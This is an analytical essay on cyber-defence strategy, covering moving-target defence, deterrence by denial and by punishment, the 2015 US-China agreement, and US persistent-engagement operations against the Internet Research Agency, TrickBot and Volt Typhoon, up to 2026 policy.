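Moving-target defence tries to make it harder for intruders to return by changing the system. For example, a company can regularly change its servers' addresses or settings, so that what the intruder learned last time is out of date. Tulane University's *A Moving Target Defense Game with Random Searching Time* adapts FlipIt to this defence. Each time the defender moves the resource, the attacker has to search for it, which takes a random length of time. If a search takes ten days on average and has the same chance of succeeding each day, moving the resource every 20 days leaves the attacker in control 57 per cent of the time. Moving it every five days cuts this to 21 per cent.

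Moving a server helps little if attackers can quickly find it again. If their software can find it within an hour, moving it every five days protects it for less than 1 per cent of the time. Shuffling a program's memory is a similar idea, and Mythos Preview found ways past it on Linux.

### Holding access and copying once

The game's biggest limitation for defenders with secrets is its scoring. Players earn something for every day in control, so cutting an intruder's stay from 122 days to ten removes most of the gain, but a thief who wants to copy a file needs access only once. Van Dijk and colleagues say that the game suits attackers who want persistent control rather than those on a one-time mission.

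Suppose an intruder breaks in at a random moment in the 20 days between resets and needs two days to find and copy a file. He has a 90 per cent chance of finishing before the next reset. If he knows the schedule and breaks in just after a reset, he will always finish. Later resets don't affect him once he has the file. He will therefore attack if the file is worth more to him than the attack costs, almost regardless of whether the company resets monthly or weekly.

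Resets would stop an intruder only if they came before he could get from his first foothold to a finished copy of the data. That may take weeks if he has to cross a large network quietly. A company that rebuilt every machine on his route each week could then keep sending him back to the start, provided he had no foothold elsewhere. Copying a very large file, such as the weights of an AI model, could also be the slow part.

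It also matters whether the owner can make the stolen copy useless. A copied password stops working when the owner changes it. A copied encryption key can't decrypt messages sent under the next key, although it may still decrypt old messages that the thief has recorded. But the owner can't make a stolen weapon design useless this way, and a stolen customer list stays mostly accurate for years.

Many thefts fall between these cases. A spy in a minister's mailbox can copy all the old messages on the first day but has to stay to read new ones. Resets would protect most of the future messages but none of the past ones. *FlipLeakage*, a variant that Oakley and Oprea describe, allows for such thefts by letting information leak gradually.

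Scheduled resets work well against threats that depend on staying in a system: spies who read email or listen to network traffic, criminals who rent out hijacked machines, and intruders who keep a foothold for later sabotage. They also work well against stolen logins that a thief hasn't yet used or sold. They do little against a ransomware gang that encrypts everything within hours of arriving, or against a spy who wants one document and knows where it is.

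## Deterring states by denial and by punishment

A spy agency that could copy a document before the next reset may still decide not to try, either because it expects to fail or because its government fears retaliation by the document's owner. In his work on nuclear strategy, the American political scientist Glenn Snyder called the first deterrence by denial and the second deterrence by punishment.

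Snyder also distinguished both kinds of deterrence from defence in *Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961), which tried to bring deterrence and defence into one theory. Deterrence works on an enemy's intentions and defence on its capabilities, according to the passage quoted in Yamashita's *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*. A wall that stops an army is a defence whether or not the army expected it. It deters only if the generals believe beforehand that it will stop them, so a cardboard wall would deter them just as well if they thought it was real.

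### What each kind needs

In Snyder's Cold War setting, denial meant troops who could stop an invasion, and punishment meant nuclear weapons. An invader could be almost sure that the troops would fight, and could estimate the damage they would do from their number. Nuclear retaliation would do far more damage, but that damage was harder to estimate, and retaliation was less likely because the invader could retaliate too.

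Yamashita sets out a formula by Alexander George, another deterrence theorist, for when a threat should work:

*q*(*C* + *F*) > (1 − *q*)*G*

Here *q* is the chance of retaliation, *C* the attacker's cost, *F* the damage from retaliation and *G* the gain from the attack. The cost and damage together must exceed four times the gain if the chance of retaliation is one in five, and 19 times the gain if it is one in 20.

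The formula assumes that an attacker who suffers retaliation loses the gain. This is reasonable for an invader whom the defenders might drive out, but a spy keeps the copied files even if his country is punished. The basic condition for an attack, *pG* > *C* + *qF*, describes spying better. If the spy is sure to succeed at almost no cost, and the chance of punishment is one in 20, the harm from punishment must be more than 20 times the value of the files to deter him.

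Snyder conceded that deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment are not sharply distinct. The American soldiers stationed in West Berlin could not have held off a Soviet invasion for long. But an invader would have had to kill some of them, which made American retaliation more believable.

Punishment therefore works only if the attacker believes that the defender can identify him and is able and willing to hurt him, while denial requires only that he believe the defence works. *Paradigms and Challenges for Deterrence in Cyberspace* (Uribe, Apolis and colleagues, 2019), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, lists what makes these beliefs hard to create online.

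### Naming the attacker

Attribution, or working out who is responsible for an attack, is difficult because attackers route their traffic through several countries, hire criminals as a cover, or plant clues that point to someone else. When intruders stole 76 million addresses from the bank JPMorgan Chase, many people blamed Russia. By 2015 the US Justice Department had traced the theft to a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American.

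Uribe and colleagues point out that, besides identifying the attacker, a government needs to know whether the attacker intended the damage and whether it can prove its case to others. Providing proof can expose intelligence sources. After an attack wrecked computers at Sony Pictures in 2014, the US government blamed North Korea without fully explaining how it knew, and many security specialists were sceptical. Their doubts eased after a leak suggested that the Americans had access to North Korean networks, but the leak also exposed a valuable source of intelligence.

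Imperfect attribution can still deter attacks, because an attacker can't be sure how well it has hidden its role. Uribe and colleagues also expect the worst attacks to be the easiest to attribute, since few attackers are capable of them. This is plausible, but they didn't base it on data.

Late detection makes the problem worse, because a government cannot retaliate for a theft it doesn't know about. Denial avoids most of these difficulties, since a defence can stop an intruder whoever he is.

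### Drawing a line and risking a fight

A government also has to decide which attacks deserve punishment. International law has rules for armed attacks, but it is unclear when a cyberattack becomes one. Uribe and colleagues ask whether a single death would be enough. Most spying and disruption falls below any line that a government is likely to draw. A government that states its line exactly shows rivals how much they can do without being punished, but if it leaves the line vague, they may cross it by mistake.

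Retaliation could also start a larger conflict. The United States depends on computers more than most of its rivals do, so it could lose more in an exchange of cyberattacks. It can respond with sanctions or military force instead, but moving the dispute outside cyberspace may widen it.

*Cyber Deterrence Revisited* (Soesanto 2022) describes American war games in which these worries kept players from acting. In a 2011 game, one side suffered cyberattacks before any shooting began and did not retaliate, because the attacks seemed annoying rather than crippling. Yet when the same players considered launching cyberattacks, they held back for fear of a nuclear response. In a 2010 game with some 600 participants, by the time the Americans discussed how to deter the attacking country, its leaders had already predicted how the Americans would react and decided that the attack was worth it. War games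 are weak evidence of what real leaders would do, but they show how a threat can fail even when the side making it has plenty of weapons.

### Showing strength without giving it away

Threats of cyber retaliation tend to be vague because once a country demonstrates an exploit, its rivals can look for the flaw and fix it. Missiles, by contrast, remain just as useful after a country parades them. In a 2013 war game, one side tried to use cyber operations to hint at its abilities without seeming aggressive, but the other side did not distinguish these hints from aggression.

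A country's past attacks can show other states what it is able to do. Stuxnet, which many people attribute to the United States and Israel, showed that its makers could damage machines in a heavily protected nuclear plant. Soesanto asks whether the reputation they gained has restrained Iran or made it work harder to catch up, and finds too little research to answer the question.

Denial has a similar problem. Snyder's view that an enemy can assess denial more easily than punishment holds for tanks and soldiers, but network defences are mostly invisible from outside. The details that would make a defender's claims convincing could also help an intruder get past the defences. Ferguson-Walter's pilot team, for example, learned how to avoid the decoys' alarms after reading the manual. An attacker who doubts a claim can often test it with little effort by trying to break in, so he may believe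 in a defence only after it has stopped him.

Soesanto doubts that strong defences deter much, even when attackers know about them. A laptop kept offline behind thick concrete might attract the most skilled and persistent spies, because it looks important. He also says that the available data show no correlation between what organisations spend on security and how often intruders breach them. But spending could still have a real benefit that the data hide, because organisations that attract more attacks probably spend more.

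### Nye's four mechanisms

Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist, argued in 2017 that the debate focused too much on punishment. He described four ways to discourage an attack and expected each to work on different attackers. The table is based on the summary by Uribe and colleagues.

| Mechanism | Why the attacker holds back | Where Nye expected it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fears retaliation | States and other groups, mainly for major uses of force, with sanctions for lesser attacks |
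| Denial | Expects to fail or to gain too little | Small states, criminals and other groups, but only imperfectly against advanced states |
| Entanglement | Would share the damage | Major states such as China, but less so North Korea |
| Norms | Would lose its good reputation | Major states and some other groups, but less so rogue states |

Nye thought denial worked less well against major states because a large intelligence agency can get through most defences with enough time and effort. This is consistent with Ebel and Mitra's model, in which deterrence costs more when the target is more valuable. But an agency has limited skilled staff, so it might still drop a well-defended target that it only moderately wants. Defences that stop ordinary criminals also give government investigators more time to pursue spies.

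Uribe and colleagues compare entanglement to two enemies sharing a rowboat. Neither would drill a hole under the other's seat, because both would sink. If a Chinese attack shut down the American power grid, for instance, the damage to trade would also hurt China.

Soesanto rejects this idea because countries with close ties attack each other anyway. Allies spy on one another. Hackers with suspected links to North Korea have targeted security researchers in China, on which the North Korean government depends. In 2017 attackers planted Triton, malware that disables industrial safety systems, in a Saudi oil refinery. The security company FireEye linked the operation to a Russian state institute. Russia was seeking better relations with Saudi Arabia at the time.

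The first two examples involve spying. A country can copy its trading partner's secrets without damaging their trade, so entanglement gives it little reason to stop. Triton is a better counterexample because it could have killed people, although an accident at one Saudi refinery would not have done much harm to Russia. Entanglement might therefore discourage an attack on a whole economy while doing almost nothing to protect a company's designs.

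Norms have a mixed record too. Several governments now publicly name the states behind attacks, hoping to embarrass them. Soesanto reports that most hacking groups respond by changing their methods, and knows of only one, APT3, that disappeared after exposure. An anonymous group called Intrusion Truth had published the identities of APT3's members in 2017, before any government acted.

### Whether deterrence is the right idea

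Richard Harknett, another political scientist, disputed Nye's argument in *Is Deterrence Possible in Cyberspace?* (Harknett and Nye 2017), an exchange between the two in *International Security*. Harknett had already developed his objection with Michael Fischerkeller. They argued that states are in constant contact online and that adversaries attack each other every day below the level of armed conflict. In their view, deterrence has already failed for these attacks, so it makes no sense to base a strategy on it. They regarded indictments, sanctions and public blame as weak punishments that governments use because they can't credibly threaten stronger ones, and thought adding more would not help. They proposed persistent engagement instead, the doctrine of continuously contesting adversaries in cyberspace.

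Nye answers this kind of objection by comparing cyber deterrence with deterring crime. Nuclear deterrence has to work every time, but laws against burglary deter some burglars even though burglaries still happen. Similarly, a threat that prevents a third of cyberattacks is worth having, even though people see only the attacks it fails to prevent. The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* also suggests that states should tell each other more explicitly what they won't tolerate, whereas supporters of persistent engagement often leave this to be inferred from states' operations.

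The comparison answers Harknett's claim that frequent attacks prove failure, but it does not show that any particular threat works. Police sometimes catch burglars, and courts send them to prison, but foreign intelligence officers who stay in their own country face very little risk of arrest or prison.

Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan accept that nuclear-style punishment is poorly suited to cyberspace. In 2021 they argued instead for deterrence by denial, modelled on conventional war, where a defender deters an invasion by convincing the enemy that it will not win on the battlefield. Their version of denial includes both improving one's own defences and conducting operations against the attackers' tools, infrastructure and organisations, so that the enemy loses the means to attack.

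Disabling an attacker's servers avoids the need for a disproportionate threat, but it requires more attribution than ordinary defence because the defender has to know whose servers to disable. It also blurs Snyder's distinction between intentions and capability. Disabling a server defeats the attack that depended on it, but deters the next attack only if the attacker expects to lose the replacement server too and decides that rebuilding isn't worthwhile.

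### Five officers and an agreement

The best-known attempt to change a major state's behaviour by punishment concerned the theft of business secrets. The United States had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole from American companies to help Chinese competitors. American officials accepted that states spy on each other for political and military reasons, but claimed that their own agencies did not steal for commercial advantage, a distinction China did not recognise.

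In May 2014 the Justice Department indicted five officers of the People's Liberation Army, China's military, for stealing from American companies and a labour union. The United States had never before brought such charges against Chinese state hackers. The indictment seemed to backfire at first, since China responded by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues.

The United States next threatened Chinese businesses. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that let the Treasury freeze the assets of people and companies involved in serious cyberattacks. That summer his administration signaled that it was considering sanctions against China. On 25 September 2015, during a state visit to Washington, President Xi Jinping and Obama each promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal intellectual property for commercial gain, or knowingly help anyone else do so. China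 had accepted a distinction between commercial theft and other spying that it used to reject, although both countries remained free to spy for other reasons.

Strictly speaking, this was compellence, Thomas Schelling's term for making someone stop what they are already doing. It is a better test than most cases of deterrence because researchers can compare what happened before and after.

In June 2016, FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting the Chinese state. It found that successful intrusions against organisations in the United States and 25 other countries had declined, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the September 2015 agreement between the United States and China. At least 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement.

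That timing makes it hard to credit the agreement or the sanctions threat with starting the fall. The indictment fits better, since it came just before. There are at least three other explanations:

- Xi was reorganising the military and fighting corruption within it. Tighter control could have stopped officers from stealing for private clients, whatever the Americans did. FireEye thought such reforms contributed, alongside public exposure and US pressure.
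- The work may have moved to better spies. The 2014 indictment named military officers, but the United States and its allies blamed the civilian Ministry of State Security for large campaigns they exposed in 2018 and 2021.
- The hackers may have become better at hiding. If investigators used to find 60 of every 100 intrusions and now found 15, the count would fall by three-quarters without a single theft fewer.

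These explanations can all be partly true. Xi may have found it easier to sign an agreement about thefts that he already wanted to control. The indictment could also have produced the apparent fall, because once Chinese hackers knew that the Americans could identify them by name, some might have stopped and others might have taken more care to avoid detection.

The later evidence is discouraging. According to a US indictment that Soesanto quotes, members of APT40, a group linked to the ministry, planted malware at an aircraft servicing company in New Jersey about a month after the agreement and later stole its data on fire-suppression systems. By April 2018 a senior American admiral was complaining that China was stealing technology in almost every field. In November of that year the United States accused China of breaking the agreement.

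Some people attribute the return of the thefts to the trade dispute that began in 2018, which left China with less goodwill to protect. That could account for more theft in 2018 but not for the intrusion in New Jersey, which happened while relations were still fairly good. Perhaps the thefts resumed once the reorganisation was complete. Priscilla Moriuchi, who used to run the US National Security Agency's office for cyber threats from East Asia, thought it unclear whether China had ever taken its promise seriously. If it had not, the thefts may never have really stopped.

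The threat clearly changed what China said. It may also have reduced theft, but only for a year or two, and the evidence does not separate its effect from that of Xi's reforms.

### Indictments and sanctions since then

The United States went on to use both tools widely. By early 2022 the Treasury had imposed cyber-related sanctions on close to 200 people and companies from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Soesanto saw no fall in those countries' activity against the United States. Britain's government admitted in its 2022 cyber strategy that its approach to deterrence, which included sanctions, did not yet seem to have fundamentally changed attackers' calculations.

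Neither observation proves that sanctions do nothing, because attacks might have increased even faster without them. But a large effect would probably have been visible across four countries and several years.

State hackers named in US indictments have generally stayed out of reach, but they risk arrest when they travel. In April 2018 Belgian police arrested Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was more a traditional spy than a hacker. An American jury convicted him in November 2021 of trying to steal secrets from aviation companies. In March 2021 Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin, a Russian businessman accused of trading on information that hackers had stolen. His company employed a former Russian military intelligence officer whom the FBI wanted for interfering in the 2016 US election. Such arrests probably make some hackers more reluctant to travel abroad,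 but the governments that employ them can keep spying with people who stay at home.

Soesanto concludes that deterrence would take much harsher measures, such as attacking civilian infrastructure or harassing individual hackers and their families for years. He acknowledges that many people would consider such measures unlawful and immoral. His conclusion also fails the test he applies to other people's proposals, since he has no evidence that they would deter anyone, and a state could just as easily respond by doing the same to the defender's staff.

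### Deterred or merely defeated

Shortly before the 2016 election, the American government used a hotline to warn Russia about its interference. Russian hacking then seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals. Both explanations fit the apparent slowdown, and only someone with access to the discussions in Moscow could tell which was right.

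A long period without devastating cyberattacks is also hard to interpret. The Atlantic Council has published the argument that deterrence has worked online for decades because it has kept cyber conflict below an upper limit. Soesanto objects that this is circular unless someone can show how deterrence caused the restraint. States may have avoided devastating cyberattacks because they had no reason to launch one, or because they couldn't predict the effects. American officials reportedly decided against cyberattacks on Iraqi air defences in 2003 and Libyan ones in 2011 partly because of this uncertainty, without any threat from Iraq or Libya.

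Snyder's distinction suggests something that a defender can at least try to measure. Deterrence should reduce the number of attempts, whereas defence should reduce the share that succeed. In this invented example, break-ins fall by the same amount for different reasons:

| | Serious attempts | Break-ins | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |
| After, if attackers are defeated | 1,000 | 10 | 1% |
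| After, if attackers are deterred | 200 | 10 | 5% |

Real figures would be messier because defenders miss many attempts and struggle to tell serious ones from routine scans. In Ebel and Mitra's model, attackers may also try more often as a weak defence improves, so a rise in attempts doesn't mean the defence is failing.

Uribe and colleagues describe cumulative deterrence, in which a defender wins many small contests until the adversary loses interest in starting new ones. Soesanto accepts that a network that recovers well from one attack might discourage the same attacker from returning, but doubts that this would deter the theft of sensitive data. A thief who needs to copy a file only once has no later attempts to be deterred from.

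A defender who relies on denial has to keep improving the defences, because an attacker who fails still wants the secret, now knows more about them, and may come back with a better method. Deterring him with the threat of sanctions requires keeping that threat credible, since he could break in if a new president seemed unwilling to impose sanctions, even though nothing about the network had changed.

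## Disrupting attackers on their own networks

A government can break into an attacker's servers and stop an attack before it reaches its target, even if nobody believes the government's threats. The United States made this official policy in 2018, when it adopted persistent engagement, the doctrine of constant contest that Harknett prefers to deterrence. The accompanying policy, defend forward, is to disrupt malicious cyber activity at its source, outside US networks.

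### The doctrine and its theory

The founding document is *Achieve and Maintain Cyberspace Superiority*, by US Cyber Command, which runs the US military's hacking and network defence. The command promised to seize the initiative, make operations harder for adversaries and force them to shift resources to defence. The Pentagon adopted the phrase "defend forward" in its own cyber strategy that September. According to War on the Rocks' *Defending Forward*, the Pentagon's strategy emphasised resilience as much as its predecessor had, but the two led to very different behaviour.

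Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory and later expanded it into a book with Emily Goldman. Harknett had been a scholar-in-residence at Cyber Command and had advised on drafting its concepts, so he was partly defending his own work.

Fischerkeller and Harknett's theory starts from what they call constant contact. A foreign hacker can always reach any computer on the internet, whereas an army has to cross a border to reach its enemy. A state that waits for an attack before acting will therefore always be catching up. Its rivals also have a reason never to stop, because many small thefts can add up to a large gain without any of them justifying a war. The two conclude that planners should assume adversaries will keep attacking regardless of any threats made against them.

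In their view, a state can still change who has the initiative, and the side that moves first leaves the other with extra work. For example, a defender who finds an unnoticed flaw in a popular router and gets it fixed forces attackers to look for another. If attackers find the flaw first, defenders have to search for intruders who may already be inside thousands of networks.

The theory relies on tacit limits instead of explicit threats. Lonergan and Montgomery (2022), in *What is the Future of Cyber Deterrence?*, summarise Fischerkeller's idea that rivals who keep meeting online will gradually learn what the other will tolerate. He calls the result "agreed competition". Two states might, for example, keep hacking each other's ministries but leave hospitals alone, without ever having promised to. Lonergan and Montgomery, who criticise the theory, point out that cyber operations send ambiguous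 signals. Players in the 2013 war game mistook hints for aggression, which suggests that states may struggle to learn limits this way.

### Cost as a by-product

Officials usually explain these operations as a way to impose costs, but Fischerkeller and Harknett (2020) argue in *Persistent Engagement and Cost Imposition* that this reverses cause and effect. Deterrence uses costs to persuade attackers not to attack, whereas persistent engagement provides security by closing off their opportunities. Attackers then have to spend more, but the defence doesn't depend on their deciding that attacking is no longer worthwhile.

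An agency with 100 hackers can run 120 operations a year if each takes ten person-months. If the United States keeps publishing the agency's tools and breaking into its servers, so that each operation takes another five person-months of rebuilding and checking, the agency has time for only 80, a third fewer. The basic condition, *pG* > *C* + *qF*, may still hold for every one of the 80, in which case nobody at the agency has been deterred.

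The agency could return to 120 operations by hiring another 50 hackers. The doctrine therefore works better when hackers are scarce, and AI that does part of their work would make them less scarce.

Fischerkeller and Harknett add that some successful operations impose no cost. If Americans read an adversary's plans undetected and use them to improve US defences, the adversary spends nothing extra. They call this a benefit gained.

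Official documents have never kept to this distinction. In its vision, Cyber Command promised to erode adversaries' belief that attacking is worthwhile, and *New leader wants Cyber Command to be more aggressive* (Pomerleau, 2018) quotes its aim to "influence the calculations of our adversaries". In the White House's *National Cyber Strategy* (2018), President Trump promised to deter and, if necessary, punish. Official documents still mixed the two in 2026.

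How to judge the results depends on the aim. If the aim is to persuade attackers to stop, continued attacks mean failure. But attacks will continue even when a policy of using up attackers' time and closing off their routes works, so that policy has to be judged by how much the attacks achieve.

### How an operation works

Many operations begin on a friendly country's network. In what Cyber Command calls a hunt forward operation, a government invites an American team to search its systems for intruders. The host gets help removing them, and the Americans see tools that the same intruders may later use against the United States.

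The team can then either keep watching quietly, which may reveal more of the attacker's plans, or use what it has learned, which lets the attacker know that someone has found him.

One way to disrupt attackers is to publish their tools. Cyber Command uploads malware to VirusTotal, a website that checks files against many antivirus products and shares them with security companies. The companies can then update their products to detect the malware, which protects even customers who don't know about the operation. Fischerkeller and Harknett quote industry analysts who expected an upload "to at least cause the attacker to adapt". The amount of work this takes the attacker depends on how high the published clues rank in Bianco's pyramid of pain.

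Cyber Command can also break into the attacker's servers and disable them. When the servers or hijacked machines are in the United States, the FBI usually carries out the operation under a court order. Mondaq's *Declassified* describes an FBI programme for remote surveillance and disruption with a court's permission. It also describes a "best athlete" rule, under which the agency or partner with the strongest authority, access or capability leads each phase. Many attackers use servers in several countries, so a single operation may need the military, the FBI, foreign police and a software company.

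### The Internet Research Agency, 2018

The best-known early operation was against the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company that ran fake American accounts on social media. According to press reports in early 2019, Cyber Command cut off the company's internet access on the day of the November 2018 midterm elections and for about a day afterwards.

Fischerkeller and Harknett treat this as a success for persistent engagement. Relying on public reports, they write that because Cyber Command let the Russians know it was inside their systems, staff "likely" looked for other intrusions and worried about what the Americans had learned, when they could have been working on the election. A news outlet linked to the company admitted damage to some of its storage equipment but called the attack a failure.

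The only measured effect is an outage of a day or two. Even a short outage could be valuable at the right time, because false claims about voting do the most harm while people are voting and officials are counting. But the company had already had months to spread its messages before election day, and nobody has published a comparison of how much it posted with how much it would have posted otherwise.

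### TrickBot, 2020

TrickBot was a botnet, a network of hijacked computers under one group's control. Its operators had infected more than a million machines since 2016 and sold ransomware gangs access to them. American officials feared that one of those gangs would lock up election systems in November 2020.

In late September, someone sent the infected computers a false settings file. It replaced the addresses of the gang's servers with an address that points a computer back to itself, so the computers could no longer receive the gang's commands. Newspapers, citing US officials, later identified Cyber Command as the sender. In October, Microsoft used a court order to attack the same botnet, apparently without coordinating with the military.

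Microsoft reported that it found 69 servers the botnet depended on and disabled 62 of them. The gang tried to add 59 more, and Microsoft disabled all but one of those. By 18 October, it had disabled 120 of the 128 servers, or 94 per cent.

The gang had set up most of a new network within about a week, so the 94 per cent reflects Microsoft's effort as much as the damage to the gang. TrickBot was spreading again early in 2021, and in May the security company Check Point ranked it as the most common malware it detected, although police had taken down a larger rival, Emotet, that January. The gang abandoned TrickBot in 2022, by which time it had newer tools.

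No ransomware attack disrupted the 2020 election, which was the outcome officials wanted. This is weak evidence that the operation worked, since nobody knows whether the gang or its customers had planned an attack. But the operation was meant to cover only a few weeks, so keeping the gang busy replacing servers may have been enough.

### Volt Typhoon's routers, 2023

Volt Typhoon is a Chinese state group that breaks into American water, power and transport systems, where it could cause damage during a war. It hid by sending its traffic through hundreds of routers in American homes and small offices, most of them too old to receive security updates. A water company's logs would therefore show a connection from a nearby town.

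In December 2023 the FBI, with a court's permission, sent commands to these routers that deleted the malware and blocked the group from reconnecting. Restarting a router removed the block, and the group could then infect it again.

The operators tried to rebuild at once. Lumen, an internet carrier whose researchers were tracking the botnet, watched them try to take over about 3,000 devices in a few days that December. Lumen blocked traffic to their servers and reported in February 2024 that the attempt had failed. In November 2024 another company, SecurityScorecard, reported that the botnet was growing again.

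The takedown therefore seems to have deprived the group of one botnet for most of a year, much longer than the few weeks that criminal booters lost. But the group used the botnet only to hide its activity, and it could use other relays in the meantime. Deleting malware from home routers also did not remove the group from victims' networks, such as a water company's. In February 2024 US agencies warned that Volt Typhoon had kept access to some of those networks for at least five years.

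### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration made offensive operations more prominent in March 2026. In *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (White House, 2026), it promised to "detect, confront, and defeat" adversaries before they breach American networks and to erode their capacity, which is close to persistent engagement. It also promised to use every instrument of national power to "raise the costs for their aggression", which treats cost as the means of persuading them. The successes it claimed include seizing $15 billion from online scammers and supporting military operations against Iran and Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro, but none of them is evidence that fewer intruders are getting into American networks.

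On 12 August Trump went further with a memorandum, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). It creates a programme in which private companies can hack foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. They may enter a group's systems secretly to collect information, or manipulate, disrupt and destroy those systems. The main conditions are:

- One director from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security oversee the programme, and they must review each operation and approve it in writing.
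- They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to count as a use of force under international law.
- A company that finds it has hit an American person or computer by mistake must stop and report it.
- The two departments may require a company to put up at least $1 million, which it forfeits if it breaks its contract.

The programme excludes only groups that are part of a foreign government, such as intelligence agencies, or "wholly" under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. A Russian ransomware gang that occasionally works for the intelligence services would therefore be a legitimate target, although Moscow might not see an attack on it as ordinary policing.

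The directors had 60 days, until 11 October, to agree on procedures. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the Justice Department was still working through the rules in September. In *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime*, Harding (2026) considers the memorandum an important signal to adversaries but expects much to depend on how officials carry it out and how much risk companies will accept.

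The FBI's first public cyber strategy, published on 9 September, defines the mission of the bureau's cyber programme as imposing cost on adversaries. Where the FBI can't arrest hackers, it plans to take away their servers, money and tools, so that attacking Americans becomes "harder, costlier, and riskier". Matishak (2026) reports in *FBI puts its cyber strategy on paper* that the bureau has carried out 50 "sequenced operations" since the start of 2025. One removed Russian military intelligence from American home routers. Another targeted the Lumma infostealer, which soon began to recover.

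The military has been moving in the same direction. Defence officials had previewed a new Pentagon strategy built around offensive operations, AI and closer ties with industry. On 2 September, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that it was close to publication. On 22 September, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered Cyber Command to use its existing powers to help keep foreign states out of American elections. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth Issues Memo to Counter Foreign Threats to Elections* lists the directives.

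More recent steps focus on defence at home. On 26 October the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, promised an "aggressive, anticipatory" approach. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA 2030 Sets Out 'Aggressive, Anticipatory' Cyber Defense Strategy* describes plans to detect intruders quickly, evict them and keep essential services running.

The FBI began a 90-day campaign to advise organisations on 30 November. According to MeriTalk's *FBI Launches 90-Day Countershift Cyber Defense Campaign*, the bureau had seen attackers use an automated tool to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. That is probably too little time to approve and launch an operation to stop a particular attack, so the government would have to disable the attackers' servers or tools beforehand.

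### Escalation and friction with allies

Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, accepted Cyber Command's description of the problem in 2018 and thought its new way of operating was appropriate, but he worried in *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace* that it could start an endless conflict. In later work he framed this as a question about feedback. The conflict calms down if American operations leave adversaries with less time to attack, but each round makes the next one worse if adversaries respond by hiring more hackers and taking greater risks.

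The 2018 and 2020 operations did not lead to open conflict. Iran's behaviour in 2026 is more worrying, but it is poor evidence of what a state would do after losing servers, because Iran was responding to a war. According to The National's *FBI announces cyber strategy as Treasury 'cracks down' on China-linked criminals* (2026), analysts saw a sharp rise in Iran-backed cyberattacks after the United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February. Handala, a group that experts link to Iran, threatened the FBI and then hacked its director's personal email. In June the group claimed to have broken into a California water company.

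Involving private companies adds further risks. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* warns that attribution is still unreliable and that companies could expose their own networks and data to retaliation. It quotes an industry analyst who expects security chiefs to want assurances about how the programme will use the information they share. If they share less, American defenders will see less of what attackers are doing. The article also notes that China revised its law on mobilising civilians for defence 16 days after the memorandum, but the revision was probably already under way, because 16 days is very little time to draft a law.

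Allies have different complaints. An attacker's server may be in Germany or the Netherlands, and a government that welcomes an American team onto its own networks may still object when Americans disable a machine in its territory without asking. The political scientist Max Smeets warned in 2019 that the new strategy risked friction of this kind. An ally's spies may also be watching the same server, and disabling it would end their operation too. The August memorandum requires several US departments to check that operations don't interfere with each other, but its public text doesn't mention consulting allies. (It has a classified annex, which might.)

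### Counting operations

The figure of fifty operations in about 20 months measures how busy the FBI has been. Brett Leatherman, who led its cyber division, told reporters he would judge success by the bureau's usual measures, such as arrests, money recovered and victims engaged. The number of victims engaged would rise if there were more attacks. In its strategy, the FBI commits to outcomes that "reduce harm and bring relief to victims", which is a better aim but harder to measure.

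Leatherman also said the goal was to change behaviour, and pointed to a fall in ransomware payments. The FBI may be partly responsible for the fall, but it could also come from better backups, or from victims learning that paying doesn't guarantee that criminals will delete stolen files.

The August programme has a similar weakness, because the memorandum doesn't require the directors to estimate how many attacks it prevented. They must report on the programme's status within 180 days, by 8 February 2027, and every year after that. Companies that make money by proposing and carrying out operations would have an interest in a high count. CISA, at least, has promised that by late April it will publish a way of measuring the outcomes of its own strategy.

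### Campaigns disrupted, capacity intact

The most serious criticism of these operations comes from people who want more of them. In September 2026 the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, published *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi's report on Chinese hacking. They conclude that US offensive operations have disrupted individual Chinese campaigns but "have not meaningfully degraded Beijing's capacity", and that attempts to deter China have not changed its behaviour.

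The Volt Typhoon case fits this conclusion. The group lost its routers but kept much of its access, and the hackers who built the botnet were still free to build another.

Ferren and colleagues nevertheless recommend prioritising offensive operations against Chinese campaigns and scaling up court-authorised takedowns. They would combine these with sanctions, export controls, action by allies and stronger defences at home, including legal liability for companies that sell insecure products. They aim to make the United States a "far costlier target" and to stop a single break-in from spreading to thousands of other victims, but they don't expect these measures to keep China out.

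One possible reply from supporters of persistent engagement is that the doctrine was never presented as a way to change China's mind, so disrupting a campaign is a success in itself. This answers the complaint that deterrence failed, but not the complaint about capacity. Fischerkeller and Harknett themselves regard the cumulative effect on national power as a key test, and Ferren and colleagues describe a "widening asymmetry" in China's favour.

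The other reply is that the United States has done too little. Leatherman complained about waiting for large joint operations that happen half a dozen times a year, and wants many more. He may be right, since attackers who have months to recover from each operation can work normally for most of the year. But more operations won't necessarily do more damage if they keep hitting servers that are cheap to replace, and supporters could explain away any failure by saying there should have been more.

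Offensive operations are only partly responsible for the gap. Ferren and colleagues also blame insecure products, old infrastructure and unsteady policy at home, and Fischerkeller and Harknett count resilience as part of persistent engagement. BISI's *Trump's Cyber Strategy* warns that cuts to CISA's workforce and delays to incident-reporting rules could weaken basic defences while the government concentrates on offence. An operation that deprives China of a botnet for a year is worth less if China can still get into the same water companies through old flaws.

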